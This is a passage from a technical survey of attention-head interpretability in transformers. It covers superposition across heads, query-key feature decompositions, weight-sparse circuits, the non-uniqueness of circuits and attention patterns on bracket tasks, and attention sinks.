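In Pythia, a small induction head for the word "you" draws almost equally on two of the original heads. He and colleagues counted how many original heads it takes to supply 90% of each small head's output. For about half of the small heads the answer was one, for a quarter it was two, and for the rest three or more. (Elsewhere in the paper they put the share that spans several heads at a quarter, not a half.)

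In one set of tests, the replacement left about 11% of the variance in the layer's output unexplained, and most of the small heads were inactive. The small heads are also not fully independent, because they share queries and keys in groups of 64 in Pythia and 128 in Llama. The heads in a group attend to the same tokens and differ only in the information they move. The fit was much worse when the queries and keys had fewer dimensions than in the original model. Lorsa therefore separates the information being moved better than it separates the reasons for moving it.

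### Explaining a score by pairs of features

If both tokens' vectors are sums of features, the attention score before the softmax is a sum over pairs of features:

$$q_i \cdot k_j = \sum_{a,b} f_a(i)\, f_b(j)\; w_a^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, w_b + \text{remainder}.$$

Here $f_a(i)$ is the strength of feature $a$ at token $i$, $w_a$ is its direction, and $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the head's query and key matrices. The largest terms explain why the head attended where it did. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, find the features with sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rewrite a vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary.

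Kamath and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", which the model continues with "Sally". In the heads responsible, some terms favoured any name, and others favoured the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from the keys of the relevant heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunts' names. They had to do this in 3 to 10% of the model's heads, probably because other heads compensate when only a few change.

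When the model is asked whether bananas are yellow, one set of heads attends from the colour to "banana" if the two match, and another set attends between the same two tokens if they clash. So the same attention edge can indicate a match or a clash, depending on the head. Replacing the "yellow" feature with a "red" one in only these heads' queries moved attention from the first set to the second and changed the answer from yes to no. This is strong evidence that the pair of features drives the attention, at least on this question.

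The method explains attention scores, but an attention weight also depends on the scores of all the competing tokens. The part of a score left unexplained can also matter. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, Kamath and colleagues showed that a "correct answer" feature attracts attention to the right option, but they could not see how the model had worked out which option was right, because that computation was hidden in the error terms. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) also splits scores into contributions from features, and measures how much of each score remains unexplained.

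### A few directions out of 64

Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, get candidate features from the head's own weights, without training a dictionary. They use the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple terms. For a head in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, there are 64 of them:

$$W_Q^\top W_K = \sum_{k=1}^{64} \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top.$$

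Each term measures how strongly the reading token's vector points along $u_k$ and the other token's along $v_k$, weighted by $\sigma_k$. The attention score is the sum of the 64 terms.

Franco and Crovella find the terms that matter by discarding the largest set whose sum is zero or less. For example, if a score of 9 is the sum of 6, 3, 2, 1, −1 and −2, they discard the last four, which sum to zero, and keep 6 and 3. In GPT-2 small, typically 20 or fewer of the 64 terms remained, and often only two or three. A head that attends to the previous token relied mostly on one term, while a head that detects repeated tokens used many, as one would expect if it has to compare the tokens in every respect.

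They then traced these directions back to the earlier heads that write along them. The test sentences resembled "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Removing the relevant part of an earlier head's output almost always made the model worse at this task, and doubling it made the model better, although the interventions typically changed the length of a token's vector by less than 1%.

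The small counts are weak evidence by themselves, because a rule that lets positive and negative terms cancel tends to leave few terms anyway. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, ran a better test. They rotated the directions at random while keeping every $\sigma_k$ the same, and the sparsity disappeared. To account for competition between tokens, they also measured each token's score relative to the average of the others, a method from Franco and Crovella (2025), *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*. In the Pythia-160M heads they examined, one to four directions were usually enough, and the number fell during training.

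There is a theoretical reason to expect this. Franco and colleagues consider a simplified head that should attend only when one feature is present in the query token and another in the key token. They prove that if the features are spread evenly in all directions, training produces a matrix with a single term, whose $u$ and $v$ point exactly along the two features. In real models nobody knows the true features, so the alignment there remains an inference. The method also analyzes each head separately, so it can distinguish several functions within one head but can't identify a function spread across several heads.

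### Taking the weights apart

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026), published by the interpretability company Goodfire, presents a method that decomposes each weight matrix into a sum of pieces. Each piece reads from one direction and writes to another, and in an attention layer it can span all the heads.

A second network estimates how important each piece is for each token. Training favours decompositions in which few pieces are important, but the model's output has to stay nearly the same when the unimportant ones are partly or wholly removed, in any combination. Two pieces that cancel each other therefore both have to count as important, because removing only one would change the output. There are too many combinations to test them all, so Braun and colleagues sample some at random and search for others that change the output most.

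They applied this to a language model with 67 million parameters, four layers and six heads per layer. The model used about 10,000 pieces in total, with an average of 205 per token. In the second layer, one query piece and one key piece together produced attention to recent tokens, and removing their interaction destroyed that attention in every head that had a substantial amount of it. The same query piece, with another key piece, produced attention to punctuation and line breaks, again in most of the heads.

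One head therefore performed several functions, each of which involved several heads. This is the clearest evidence of both parts of attention superposition, though it comes from a small model. It probably wouldn't satisfy Luger and colleagues, because attention to recent tokens is already visible in individual heads.

The decomposition loses a good deal of the original model's performance. Keeping only the important pieces raised the prediction error from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cut-off for importance. The original model had reached that level after 8 to 12% of its training. A long enough search also found damaging combinations. The divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40 after 320.

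Braun and colleagues assume that a network doesn't use all its mechanisms on every input, and their training rewards decompositions that look modular. But when they made eight times as many pieces available, the number in use stayed about the same, which was not built into the method. If the method were inventing pieces to lower its training penalty, one would expect it to use more when more were available.

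### Whether the units are the model's own

A replacement can reproduce a layer's output while computing it differently. He and colleagues found that Lorsa left 11.3% of the variance unexplained when it learned its own queries and keys, and 12.4% when it had to use the original ones. The second figure could be higher because the original heads are in superposition, so that none of them has the clean patterns Lorsa needs. It could also be higher because Lorsa learned another way to produce the same output, and the error alone can't distinguish the two explanations.

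The form of the replacement also affects what counts as one unit. Lorsa has separate induction heads for surnames, for abbreviations, for Italian and for the token "ve". Copying whatever came next may be a single function, but a head that writes in only one direction can't perform all of it. Luger and colleagues make this objection to both Lorsa and the multi-token features of Jermyn and colleagues.

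Another problem is that features miss some of the model's computation. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes replacement models that match the original exactly on a given text because error terms supply whatever the features miss. Removing the error terms from the residual stream severely disrupts the model, so the features alone are not enough to reproduce its behavior.

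Simple units may not exist for every attention pattern. Jermyn and colleagues tried to rebuild patterns from features that each pair one query direction with one key direction. They struggled to get the normalised error below about 25% with a reasonable number of active features. About a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, and adding more features didn't help. They suspect the approach is at fault, but can't rule out a training problem.

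### Training a model with few weights

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, train a model whose own parts are easier to separate, so they don't need a replacement. They train a small transformer on Python code, and after every training step they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. The share of non-zero weights starts at 100% and falls gradually, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. With so few connections, the model can't easily represent one concept across many of its parts.

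To find a circuit, they choose a task and learn which neurons and channels (single entries of the vectors inside the model) they can delete, looking for the smallest remaining set that still does the task well. They delete a component by fixing its activity at its average, so it no longer responds to the text.

In one task, the model has to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The full circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections:

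1. In the first layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first signal as its key and the second as its value. The last token's query is a positive constant, so it attends to the opening mark and receives its type.
3. The model outputs the matching mark.

The circuit is sufficient, because the model does the task almost perfectly when everything else is fixed at its average. Gao and colleagues also tested whether their circuits are necessary by disabling only the circuit, and performance collapsed. Averaged over 20 tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same prediction error.

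These tests don't fully establish that a circuit is a functional module, because removing a module must also have little effect on other tasks. The quotation circuit uses only 9 of the 41 connections its main components have to the rest of the network. The others may well serve other tasks.

Sparse weights differ from sparse attention because a weight of zero is zero for every text, while an attention edge that is negligible in one text can be strong in the next. In the quotation circuit, the same few weights produce an edge to the opening mark, wherever it is. SPARTAN's penalty doesn't apply to weights, so its weight matrices can be completely dense.

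The opposite combination occurs in another of Gao's circuits, which decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One head spreads its attention almost evenly over the whole text and averages a signal that marks opening brackets. This average indicates how deeply the list is nested, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough for two brackets. The first head's attention pattern would not suggest that it counts brackets.

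Gao and colleagues used the circuit to predict the model's mistakes. They expected an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment to raise the average and produce one closing bracket too many, and a very long nested list to dilute the average and produce one too few. The complete model made both mistakes, which is better evidence for the explanation than the circuit's small size.

Models with sparse weights need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the most capable models. At a fixed total size, having fewer non-zero weights makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed makes circuits smaller and predictions better. Even in small sparse models, the circuits for harder tasks contain components that mix several concepts.

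It is also uncertain whether ordinary models work the same way. As a first test, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with linear maps that translate between its activity and that of an existing dense model. They changed the quotation-type signal in the sparse model from double to single and translated the change into the dense model, which then became much more likely to output a single quotation mark. A similar edit for the colon at the end of a line of code had a weaker effect. The dense model evidently represents the type of quotation mark in a form that can be changed through the maps. But training rewarded correspondence between the two models, so the result doesn't show that the dense model has a separate circuit for this task.

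## Does the task determine the attention pattern?

The bracket-counting head that Gao and colleagues found spreads its attention almost evenly over the text. A programmer would normally match brackets with a stack, a list that adds each opening bracket to the top and removes the top one at each closing bracket, so the top item is always the next bracket to close. If a transformer can do the task either way, its attention pattern depends on which solution it happened to learn as well as on the task.

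Wen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, prove that a transformer can solve a task without the attention pattern one would expect, and they trained accurate models that lack the pattern. Their task uses Dyck languages, which consist of correctly nested brackets. With two types of bracket, "{}(){()}" is a valid string and "{)(}" is not. The model reads the beginning of a string and predicts the next bracket. An opening bracket of any type may follow, unless the nesting has reached its maximum depth, but a closing bracket has to match the most recent bracket still open. One would therefore expect the final token to attend to that open bracket, and two other groups had reported stack-like patterns of this kind.

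### How a matched pair cancels out

The theorem concerns two-layer transformers with what Wen and colleagues call a minimal first layer. This layer gives each bracket a vector that depends only on its type, whether it opens or closes, and its depth, which is the number of brackets open just after it. In "{()", the depths are 1, 2 and 1. The second layer must then identify "{" as the bracket to close.

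Three invented attention patterns for the final token of "{()" all give the right answer:

| Pattern | Weight on "{" | Weight on "(" | Weight on ")" | Values of "(" and ")" | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack-like | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 and −1 | 0.98 of "{" |
| Uniform | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 and −1 | 0.33 of "{" |
| Lopsided | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1 and −2 | 0.10 of "{" |

In each case the contributions of the round brackets cancel, so only the information about "{" is left. The lopsided pattern puts 90% of the attention on two brackets that don't affect the answer.

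For this to work on every string, the weights must meet a condition. Suppose we insert extra matched pairs into the middle of a string that ends in a closing bracket. The right answer stays the same, but each pair adds

$$w_{\mathrm{open}}\,v_{\mathrm{open}} + w_{\mathrm{close}}\,v_{\mathrm{close}}$$

to the head's output, where $w$ is the exponential of a bracket's attention score and $v$ is its value vector. (Softmax also divides by the total, but the model then rescales the output to a standard size, so the division makes no difference.) If this sum isn't zero, enough pairs will swamp the information about the open bracket. The values don't depend on which token is reading, so the ratio between the two weights can't depend on it either. Written in terms of the first layer's vectors $e$ and the second layer's key and query matrices, this is the balance condition:

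$$(e_{\mathrm{open},d} - e_{\mathrm{close},d-1})^\top W_K^\top W_Q\,(e_q - e_{q'}) = 0.$$

The condition has to hold for every matching pair, at every depth $d$, and for any two closing brackets $q$ and $q'$ that might attend to the pair. Wen and colleagues compare the argument to the pumping lemma, a classical result about strings that stay valid when a section is repeated.

The condition is also sufficient if the first layer's vectors are linearly independent. The value matrix can then assign any value to each kind of bracket, so some choice of values makes every pair cancel, whatever the ratio of the weights. Only the unclosed brackets contribute, and a large enough feed-forward network can identify the deepest one.

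This is a very weak constraint on attention. If $W_K^\top W_Q$ is zero, all the scores are equal, so the condition holds and the head attends uniformly to every unmasked position. Uniform attention can therefore solve the task, even though its pattern contains no information about how the brackets are nested.

### Forty training runs

The theorem proves that such solutions exist, but not that training finds them. Wen and colleagues trained two-layer models with one head per layer on strings with two types of bracket and a depth of up to 4. The models reached at least 97% accuracy. Across 40 random initialisations, their attention patterns differed from one another by an average of 2.20 to 2.27, depending on the set-up, compared with 2.85 for random patterns. You could therefore have predicted little about a particular model's attention pattern from the task and the architecture. These varied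 patterns came from ordinary training, without the special penalty that Pruthi and colleagues needed to produce misleading ones.

When Wen and colleagues constrained the first layer to be minimal, the average difference fell to 0.24. But agreement between runs is not the same as a stack-like pattern, and they also report varied patterns that are not stack-like from models with minimal first layers. (The figure of 0.24 presumably holds for one choice of vectors, and other choices lead to other patterns.)

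If the first layer is minimal, the second layer can't be fully stack-like, because its attention scores depend only on bracket type and depth. In "{}(()", the last bracket should attend to the first "(" and not to "{", which is already closed. In "(){()", the last bracket should attend to "{" and not to the first "(". The last bracket has the same type and depth in both strings, so the scores can't favour "(" in one and "{" in the other. The models with unconstrained first layers are therefore better evidence that training doesn't reliably produce stack-like attention.

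Exact balance matters most for long strings. Suppose attention is uniform and the values of a pair are 1 and −0.9, so each pair leaves a remainder of 0.1. Five pairs leave 0.5, which is less than the contribution of 1 from an open bracket, but 200 pairs leave 20. Training on short strings penalizes the remainder only slightly. Wen and colleagues prove an approximate version of the theorem for this case, in which the deviation from balance only has to stay within a bound.

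They then added a penalty for violating the balance condition, which substantially improved accuracy on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, longer than those in the training data. Even without the penalty, models with more balanced attention tended to generalise better. This is good evidence that the theorem applies to trained models. But balance doesn't make their attention patterns any easier to interpret, because uniform attention is perfectly balanced.

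Wen and colleagues have a similar result for weights. Given any transformer and a much larger one with random weights, with high probability one can delete entries from the larger network's matrices until it behaves approximately like the smaller one. Two transformers that behave differently can therefore both match the same large network in any single matrix, except for the deleted entries. So one weight matrix may not be enough to identify a module, though a network with random weights is an extreme case.

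Both results are about single components viewed alone, which is what "myopic" means in the title, so they don't show that whole circuits are impossible to understand. Someone who saw the lopsided pattern together with the values 1 and −2 could work out that the round brackets cancel. The models are also tiny, and the bracket task may allow unusually many attention patterns. In the hidden-graph task of Nichani and colleagues, training did lead to the pattern that matches the data.

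### Counting the explanations of a small network

Looking at the whole network doesn't guarantee a single explanation either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to check a very large number of candidate explanations. Each explanation consists of an algorithm and the places in the network that carry out its steps. Their main example is a feed-forward network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

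They first listed the parts of the network that compute XOR perfectly by themselves, and then every consistent way to read the neurons in those parts as logic gates. They found 85 circuits with an average of about 536 readings each, or 45,543 explanations in total. They also searched in the opposite direction, starting with two different formulas for XOR and looking for neurons that respond to interventions exactly as a formula's intermediate steps would. Both formulas fitted perfectly, and there were 159 ways to map them onto the network.

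The numbers grew quickly with the size of the network:

| Neurons per hidden layer | Median explanations, starting from circuits | Median explanations, starting from formulas |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 8 |
| 5 | 910,000 | 3,700 |

No network had exactly one explanation by the first method, and fewer than 2% did by the second. Choosing the sparsest circuit didn't narrow the explanations to one.

I​t would be a mistake to read 45,543 as the number of seriously different theories.

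A circuit with one harmless extra connection counts as a new circuit, and XOR has only four input combinations, so the test is easy to pass. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also points out that any interpretation depends on a chosen level of detail, so some variety is unavoidable. But the two formulas for XOR are different algorithms at the same level of detail, and an intervention-based test accepted both.

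### Two circuits for one task in GPT-2

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found competing circuits in a real language model, GPT-2. They used the task from Franco and Crovella's experiments, in which the model has to complete a sentence with the name of the person receiving something. Each circuit is a set of connections between attention heads, feed-forward networks, and the model's input and output. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections.

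The first circuit has 1,158 connections and the second has 1,289. Only 96 belong to both, which is 4.1% of the connections in either. With all connections outside it set to zero, each circuit still ranks the right name above the wrong one every time. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model has no single privileged mechanism for the task, and that a circuit is one of many valid ones.

Their figures also support a milder conclusion, that the circuits overlap more than chance would predict. The model has about 32,500 connections, so two random sets of these sizes would share about 46, half as many as the two circuits share. In 20 searches with the penalty, 11 connections appeared in every circuit, whereas 20 random sets would almost certainly have none in common. Those 11 connections are over 90% accurate by themselves. Three of them, which lead from the input through the first feed-forward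 network and a late attention head to the output, reach 86.7%.

Removing any one of these three from the full model leaves it at least 99.8% accurate, but removing any two brings it down to about 31%. When Chen and colleagues excluded all three from the search, they found no circuit more than 80% accurate on the whole task. They did find good circuits for sentences that name the recipient first, and others for those that name the recipient second. So no single connection is necessary, but the circuits seem to have a common core with many possible additions.

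Circuits that share few connections may also do the same thing in different ways. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes evidence of interchangeable pathways in Llama-2 7B, several of which write the answer at the same time. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) treats this possibility as the strongest objection to its comparison of circuits, but reports that its circuits were not interchangeable when tested.

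### Constraints that narrow the choice

Very different circuits can get the right answer on the same task. Using another search method, Chen and colleagues found circuits for the name task that overlapped by as little as 6.4%. When the circuits had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token, the lowest overlap was 34%. The stricter requirement also made the circuits larger, but not by nearly enough to explain the higher overlap.

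Interventions can rule out more candidates. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which two components, A and B, each copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. Either component alone reproduces the behaviour, so a preference for the smallest circuit cannot decide between them. Setting A to 0 while the input is 1 rules out the circuit that contains only A, because that circuit outputs 0 while the full model still outputs 1 through B. Setting B to 0 instead rules out the circuit that contains only B, which leaves the circuit with both.

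The network's training also matters. Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logic gates at once and found fewer explanations per gate as the number of gates rose to four, and no clear change beyond that. In pre-trained language models, *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) finds fewer alternative groups of neurons behind confident answers than behind uncertain ones.

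The closest equivalent of the 40 bracket models for attention patterns is a study by Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*. They trained small GPT-style models up to 50 times from different starting weights and matched each head with the most similar head in the same layer of every other copy. In an eight-layer model, the average similarity was about 1.0 in the first layer and 0.70 in the fifth, on a scale where 1 means proportional patterns. Similarity was lower for longer prompts. Even 0.70 may overstate the similarity in the middle layers, because every pattern has the same first row (the first token can attend only to itself) and each head is compared only with its best match in each copy.

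Weight decay, which pulls weights toward zero during training, made the patterns of the deeper models considerably more similar and barely changed how well they predicted text. The residual stream was more stable than the heads, but Bali and colleagues measured it differently, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. A function can also reappear in a different place. In copies of the Pythia models, *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) finds that heads that attend to the previous token form at about the same point in training, after roughly 1,000 steps, but in different positions in the network.

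Weight decay and a fixed first layer make attention patterns more reproducible but don't make them match the task. A penalty on edges, like the one in SPARTAN, is more promising for that. Uniform attention to a string of 400 brackets uses 400 edges at the last token, while a stack-like pattern needs only one, so the penalty would favour the stack-like pattern. This could work only if the first layer also passed on each bracket's position, since type and depth alone don't distinguish an open bracket from one that has already been closed.

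## Does an attention weight measure influence?

Uniform attention can solve the bracket task because the value vectors of a matched pair cancel, however much weight the pair gets. A large weight therefore doesn't guarantee a large effect. Weight also differs from influence in more ordinary cases, such as the attention sink, which produces much of the sparsity in language models.

### Value length, mixing and indirect effects

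Token $j$ contributes $a_{ij}v_j$ to a head's output for token $i$, so the length of its value vector counts as much as its weight. For example, a weight of 0.9 on a value vector of length 0.01 contributes 0.009, while a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 5 contributes 0.5, about 56 times as much. The first token would still stand out more on a heat map of the weights. The relevant length is the one after the head's output matrix is applied, because that matrix can stretch or shrink the vector before it reaches the residual stream. Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) measure it this way in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*.

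After the first layer, a position's vector can also contain information from earlier tokens. For example, in "Mary left because", "left" might put a weight of 0.8 on "Mary" and 0.2 on itself in the first layer, while "because" attends only to itself. If "because" then puts 0.9 on "left" and 0.1 on itself in the second layer, information about "Mary" can reach "because" through "left", even though "because" puts no weight on "Mary" in either layer.

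Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in 2020, estimates how much information arrives by such routes. It averages the heads in each layer, assigns half of the weight to the residual stream and multiplies the resulting matrices across layers. In the example, rollout attributes 40% of "left" to "Mary" after the first layer. After the second, it attributes 55% of "because" to "because" itself, 27% to "left" and 18% to "Mary". SPARTAN's path matrix follows the same routes but uses open and closed gates instead of weights. Rollout ignores the value vectors, as does the product that Pitis and colleagues used. It also ignores the feed-forward networks, and the half share for the residual stream is only a convention. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* classes rollout as a heuristic, not a faithful causal measure.

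A token can even affect a head's output without passing on any content. The induction head that copies "Lindt" in "Vera Lindt arrived. Vera" gives almost no weight to either "Vera". But changing just one of them to "Otto" would stop the copying by breaking the match between query and key.

For a small change in the score $s_{ij}$ between two tokens, the effect on the output is

$$\frac{\partial o_i}{\partial s_{ij}} = a_{ij}(v_j - o_i).$$

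Raising a token's attention score moves the output toward that token's value and away from all the others, even if that value is zero. Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.9 on a token with a value of zero and 0.1 on a token with a value of 2, so its output is 0.2. If we delete the first token, the second gets all the weight and the output rises to 2. The first token added nothing to the weighted sum, but its presence reduced the output by a factor of ten.

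### Why an idle head needs a sink

Softmax makes a head's attention weights add up to 1 even when the text contains nothing relevant, as it did for the positions without a parent in the hidden-graph task. If the head spreads the weights evenly, it adds the average of the text's value vectors to every token, which is noise if the head has no useful function there. It can add almost nothing by putting nearly all the weight on one token with a tiny value vector. In models that generate text, the first token is convenient for this because every later token can attend to it.

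The resulting pattern has about one effective token per row, so it is extremely sparse by every measure. It looks much the same for a poem and a tax form, and it contains no information about the structure of either. In the table for "Mary left because she", the weight of 0.97 from "she" to "Mary" could reflect the grammar, but an idle head could have produced the same number because "Mary" is also the first token.

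For one kind of task, a softmax model can't avoid sinks. In *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, Ran-Milo (2026) considers sequences that start with a fixed, empty marker. The other tokens carry random numbers, and one of these tokens is a trigger. At the trigger, the model must output the average of the tokens so far, excluding the marker. At every other position it must output zero. Ran-Milo proves that if a one-layer model's worst error is small enough, then on nearly all sequences it must put nearly all of its weight on the marker at every position except the trigger.

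The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose that at an ordinary position, the head often puts a noticeable weight on an ordinary token.
2. The output there has to be close to zero whatever numbers the token carries, so the value matrix must turn a whole range of tokens into almost nothing.
3. That range includes two tokens that clearly differ in one number. Place each of them just before a trigger.
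4. The correct averages differ, but the same value matrix now erases the difference, so the model gets at least one of them wrong.

The model can't rely on cancellation here because the numbers are independent of one another, whereas in the bracket task every closed bracket had a partner that always cancelled it.

The theorem depends on the weights having to sum to a fixed total. ReLU attention replaces negative scores with zero and doesn't force the rest to sum to 1. Ran-Milo constructs a one-layer ReLU model that solves the task perfectly with no weight on the marker, because all its scores are zero except at the trigger. Trained models behaved the same way on 16-token sequences. The softmax model put almost all of its weight on the marker at every non-trigger position, while the ReLU model put almost none on it and was about as accurate.

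For deeper models, the theorem guarantees a sink in only one layer and at one position. In a four-layer model that Ran-Milo trained, at least one head had no sink. The theorem also covers only stacks of attention layers without feed-forward networks, and a head in a language model may not need to output exactly zero, so the theorem doesn't prove that sinks are necessary in language models. GPT-2 lost its sinks when Draye and colleagues trained it to use few attention edges.

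### Heads that work on code and idle on prose

Guo and colleagues call a head dormant when it contributes almost nothing and active when it contributes a lot. They first studied this in a task with a known answer, using sequences of characters with statistics taken from Shakespeare. After most characters, the next one is drawn with fixed probabilities that depend only on the current one. A "t", "e" or space is instead followed by a copy of the character before it, so "at" is followed by "a".

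Guo and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer whose head attended to the preceding character at the three trigger characters and to the start marker everywhere else. When they removed the attention block, the model did worse than chance at copying but just as well at everything else. When they removed the feed-forward network, copying stayed well above chance, but the other predictions became almost random. The attention sink at the start marker therefore appeared exactly where the predictions didn't depend on the attention block.

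They found a similar head in layer 16 of Llama 2-7B, an open model from Meta. On computer code from GitHub it attends to a variety of tokens, but on Wikipedia articles it puts most of its weight on the first token. Setting its output to zero made the model considerably worse at predicting code but barely affected its predictions for Wikipedia. Ran-Milo cites another example, a head in Google's Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the start marker.

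The head's switch out of its idle pattern is evidence of specialisation, even though the idle pattern itself is uninformative. The switch separates inputs on which the head has an effect from those on which it doesn't, and the ablation confirms this difference. The switch doesn't identify the head's function, because code differs from prose in its brackets, indentation and many repeated names, and any of these might activate the head. It also can't identify the other components that share that function, which we would need to know before calling them a functional module.

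Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, turn the switch into a number. If the sink's value vector is negligible, a head's output is

$$o_i \approx (1 - a_{i,\mathrm{sink}}) \sum_{j \neq \mathrm{sink}} \tilde a_{ij} v_j,$$

where the weights $\tilde a_{ij}$ are the remaining ones, rescaled to add up to 1. The factor in front acts as a gate. With a sink weight of 0.97 the head passes on 3% of what it reads, and with a sink weight of 0.2 it passes on 80%. Fu and colleagues compare this to a mixture of experts, a design in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. On this view the heads are the experts and the sink does the routing.

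Their own measurements suggest that the experts don't specialise much by default. In models with 2 billion parameters, the same few heads had high average gates on every dataset tested. Fu and colleagues then added a training term that rewards equal use of the heads. Activity became more even and began to vary with the dataset, and the average benchmark score for ordinary attention rose from 45.5% to 46.8%. A gate evidently makes specialisation possible without ensuring it. (An average over a dataset could also hide switching within a text. A head that responds only to apostrophes might look about equally active in every collection of English prose.)

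The Llama head's behaviour is consistent with these averages, because some heads can switch on or off depending on the input while many others stay mostly on or mostly off. Anyone looking for specialised heads should therefore compare sink weights across kinds of input, token by token if possible, rather than rely on a single sparse heat map.

### How sinks form during training

According to Guo and colleagues, large attention weights and small value vectors reinforce each other. If a token has a small value vector, attending to it does little harm, so training moves the attention of idle heads onto it. Once the token receives a lot of attention, any error in its value vector affects many predictions, so training shrinks the vector further.

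In a simplified version of the model, the sink's score provably grows like $\tfrac12 \log t$ when its value is small and constant, where $t$ is training time. The exponential of the score then grows like $\sqrt{t}$, so training for 100 times as long makes the sink's weight ten times as large relative to any other token's. The character model was making nearly perfect predictions after 1,000 steps, but its sink kept growing long afterwards. In layer 24 of OLMo-7B, an open model with saved copies from throughout training, the first token and the full stop came to receive over 90% of the attention on a short test text, averaged over all heads, as their value vectors shrank.

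*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how a model identifies the token to use. In Llama 2 7B, an early feed-forward network adds enormous numbers to a few entries of the first token's vector. The next attention layer rescales each vector to a standard size, which shrinks the first token's other entries to almost nothing. Different first tokens then have nearly the same vector, and so nearly the same key, which many heads can learn to find. In the seven Llama and Qwen models tested, over 98% of the vocabulary triggered the enormous entries when placed first.

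The enormous entries are only one way to make a sink, however. Sun and colleagues trained a series of Llama-style models from scratch, changing one design choice at a time, and measured the sink ratio, which is roughly the share of heads that have a sink:

| Design | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra rescaling after each block | 44.7% | 520 |
| Rescaling replaced by a bounded function of each entry | 61.0% | 153 |
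| Heads with 8 dimensions instead of 128 | 4.1% | 291 |
| Twice as much training data | 63.3% | 1,848 |

The last two rows are a problem for inferring structure from sparsity. Changing the size of the heads moved the sink ratio from 4% to 46%, although the models learned from the same language. The comparison is imperfect because the smaller heads also made the model worse at predicting text, but how words depend on one another can't explain most of the difference.

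### Sinks that carry information

Some sinks carry information, so it would be a mistake to discard them all as idle. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, show that a sink can also come from a head that collects information in one token and broadcasts it to all the others. They trained a small transformer to pick one token in a sequence and add a transformed copy of it to every position. One layer did this with a sink on the chosen token, whose value vector was about as long as the other tokens'. Every output in that task depends on the chosen token, so the star-shaped attention pattern is close to the correct causal graph.

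The length of the value vector separates the two cases. If a sink gets at least $1-\epsilon$ of the weight and the head's output is no longer than $\delta$, then

$$\|v_{\mathrm{sink}}\| \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V_{\max}}{1-\epsilon},$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the length of the longest value vector. With a sink weight of 0.95, an output no longer than 0.05 and a $V_{\max}$ of 1, the sink's value can't be longer than about 0.11. A broadcasting head has a long value vector at the sink and adds nearly the same vector to every token, in amounts that can differ.

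Fesser and colleagues found both kinds of sink in DINOv2, a family of vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. In the largest model, one group of sinks, mostly in the early and middle layers, had value vectors less than a fifth of the normal length. A second group, in the deeper layers, had value vectors of normal length and passed them to many other tokens. Setting a sink's value to zero made little difference in the first group and a clear difference in the second. But blocking attention to a sink in the first group was disruptive, as one would expect if the head's weight then falls on tokens with real content.

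These results come from images. The proportions may differ in language models, but the problem probably occurs there too. Fu and colleagues note that punctuation marks can receive a lot of attention and often also carry a summary of the preceding text.

### Recovering a causal graph from deep and shallow models

Mixing should make attention less informative as a network gets deeper. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, published in January 2026, tests this on simulated time series whose true causes are known. The standard system has ten variables and delays of up to five time steps, so each variable has 50 candidate causes, of which an average of about three are real. The researchers trained transformers with one or four layers to predict the next values, then tried to read the causal graph from the trained models.

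Their main method ignores the attention weights and measures how sensitive a prediction is to each past value. They prove that a past value $x_j$ is a direct cause of $y$ exactly when

$$H_j = \mathbb{E}\big[(\partial_{x_j} \log p(y \mid x))^2\big] > 0,$$

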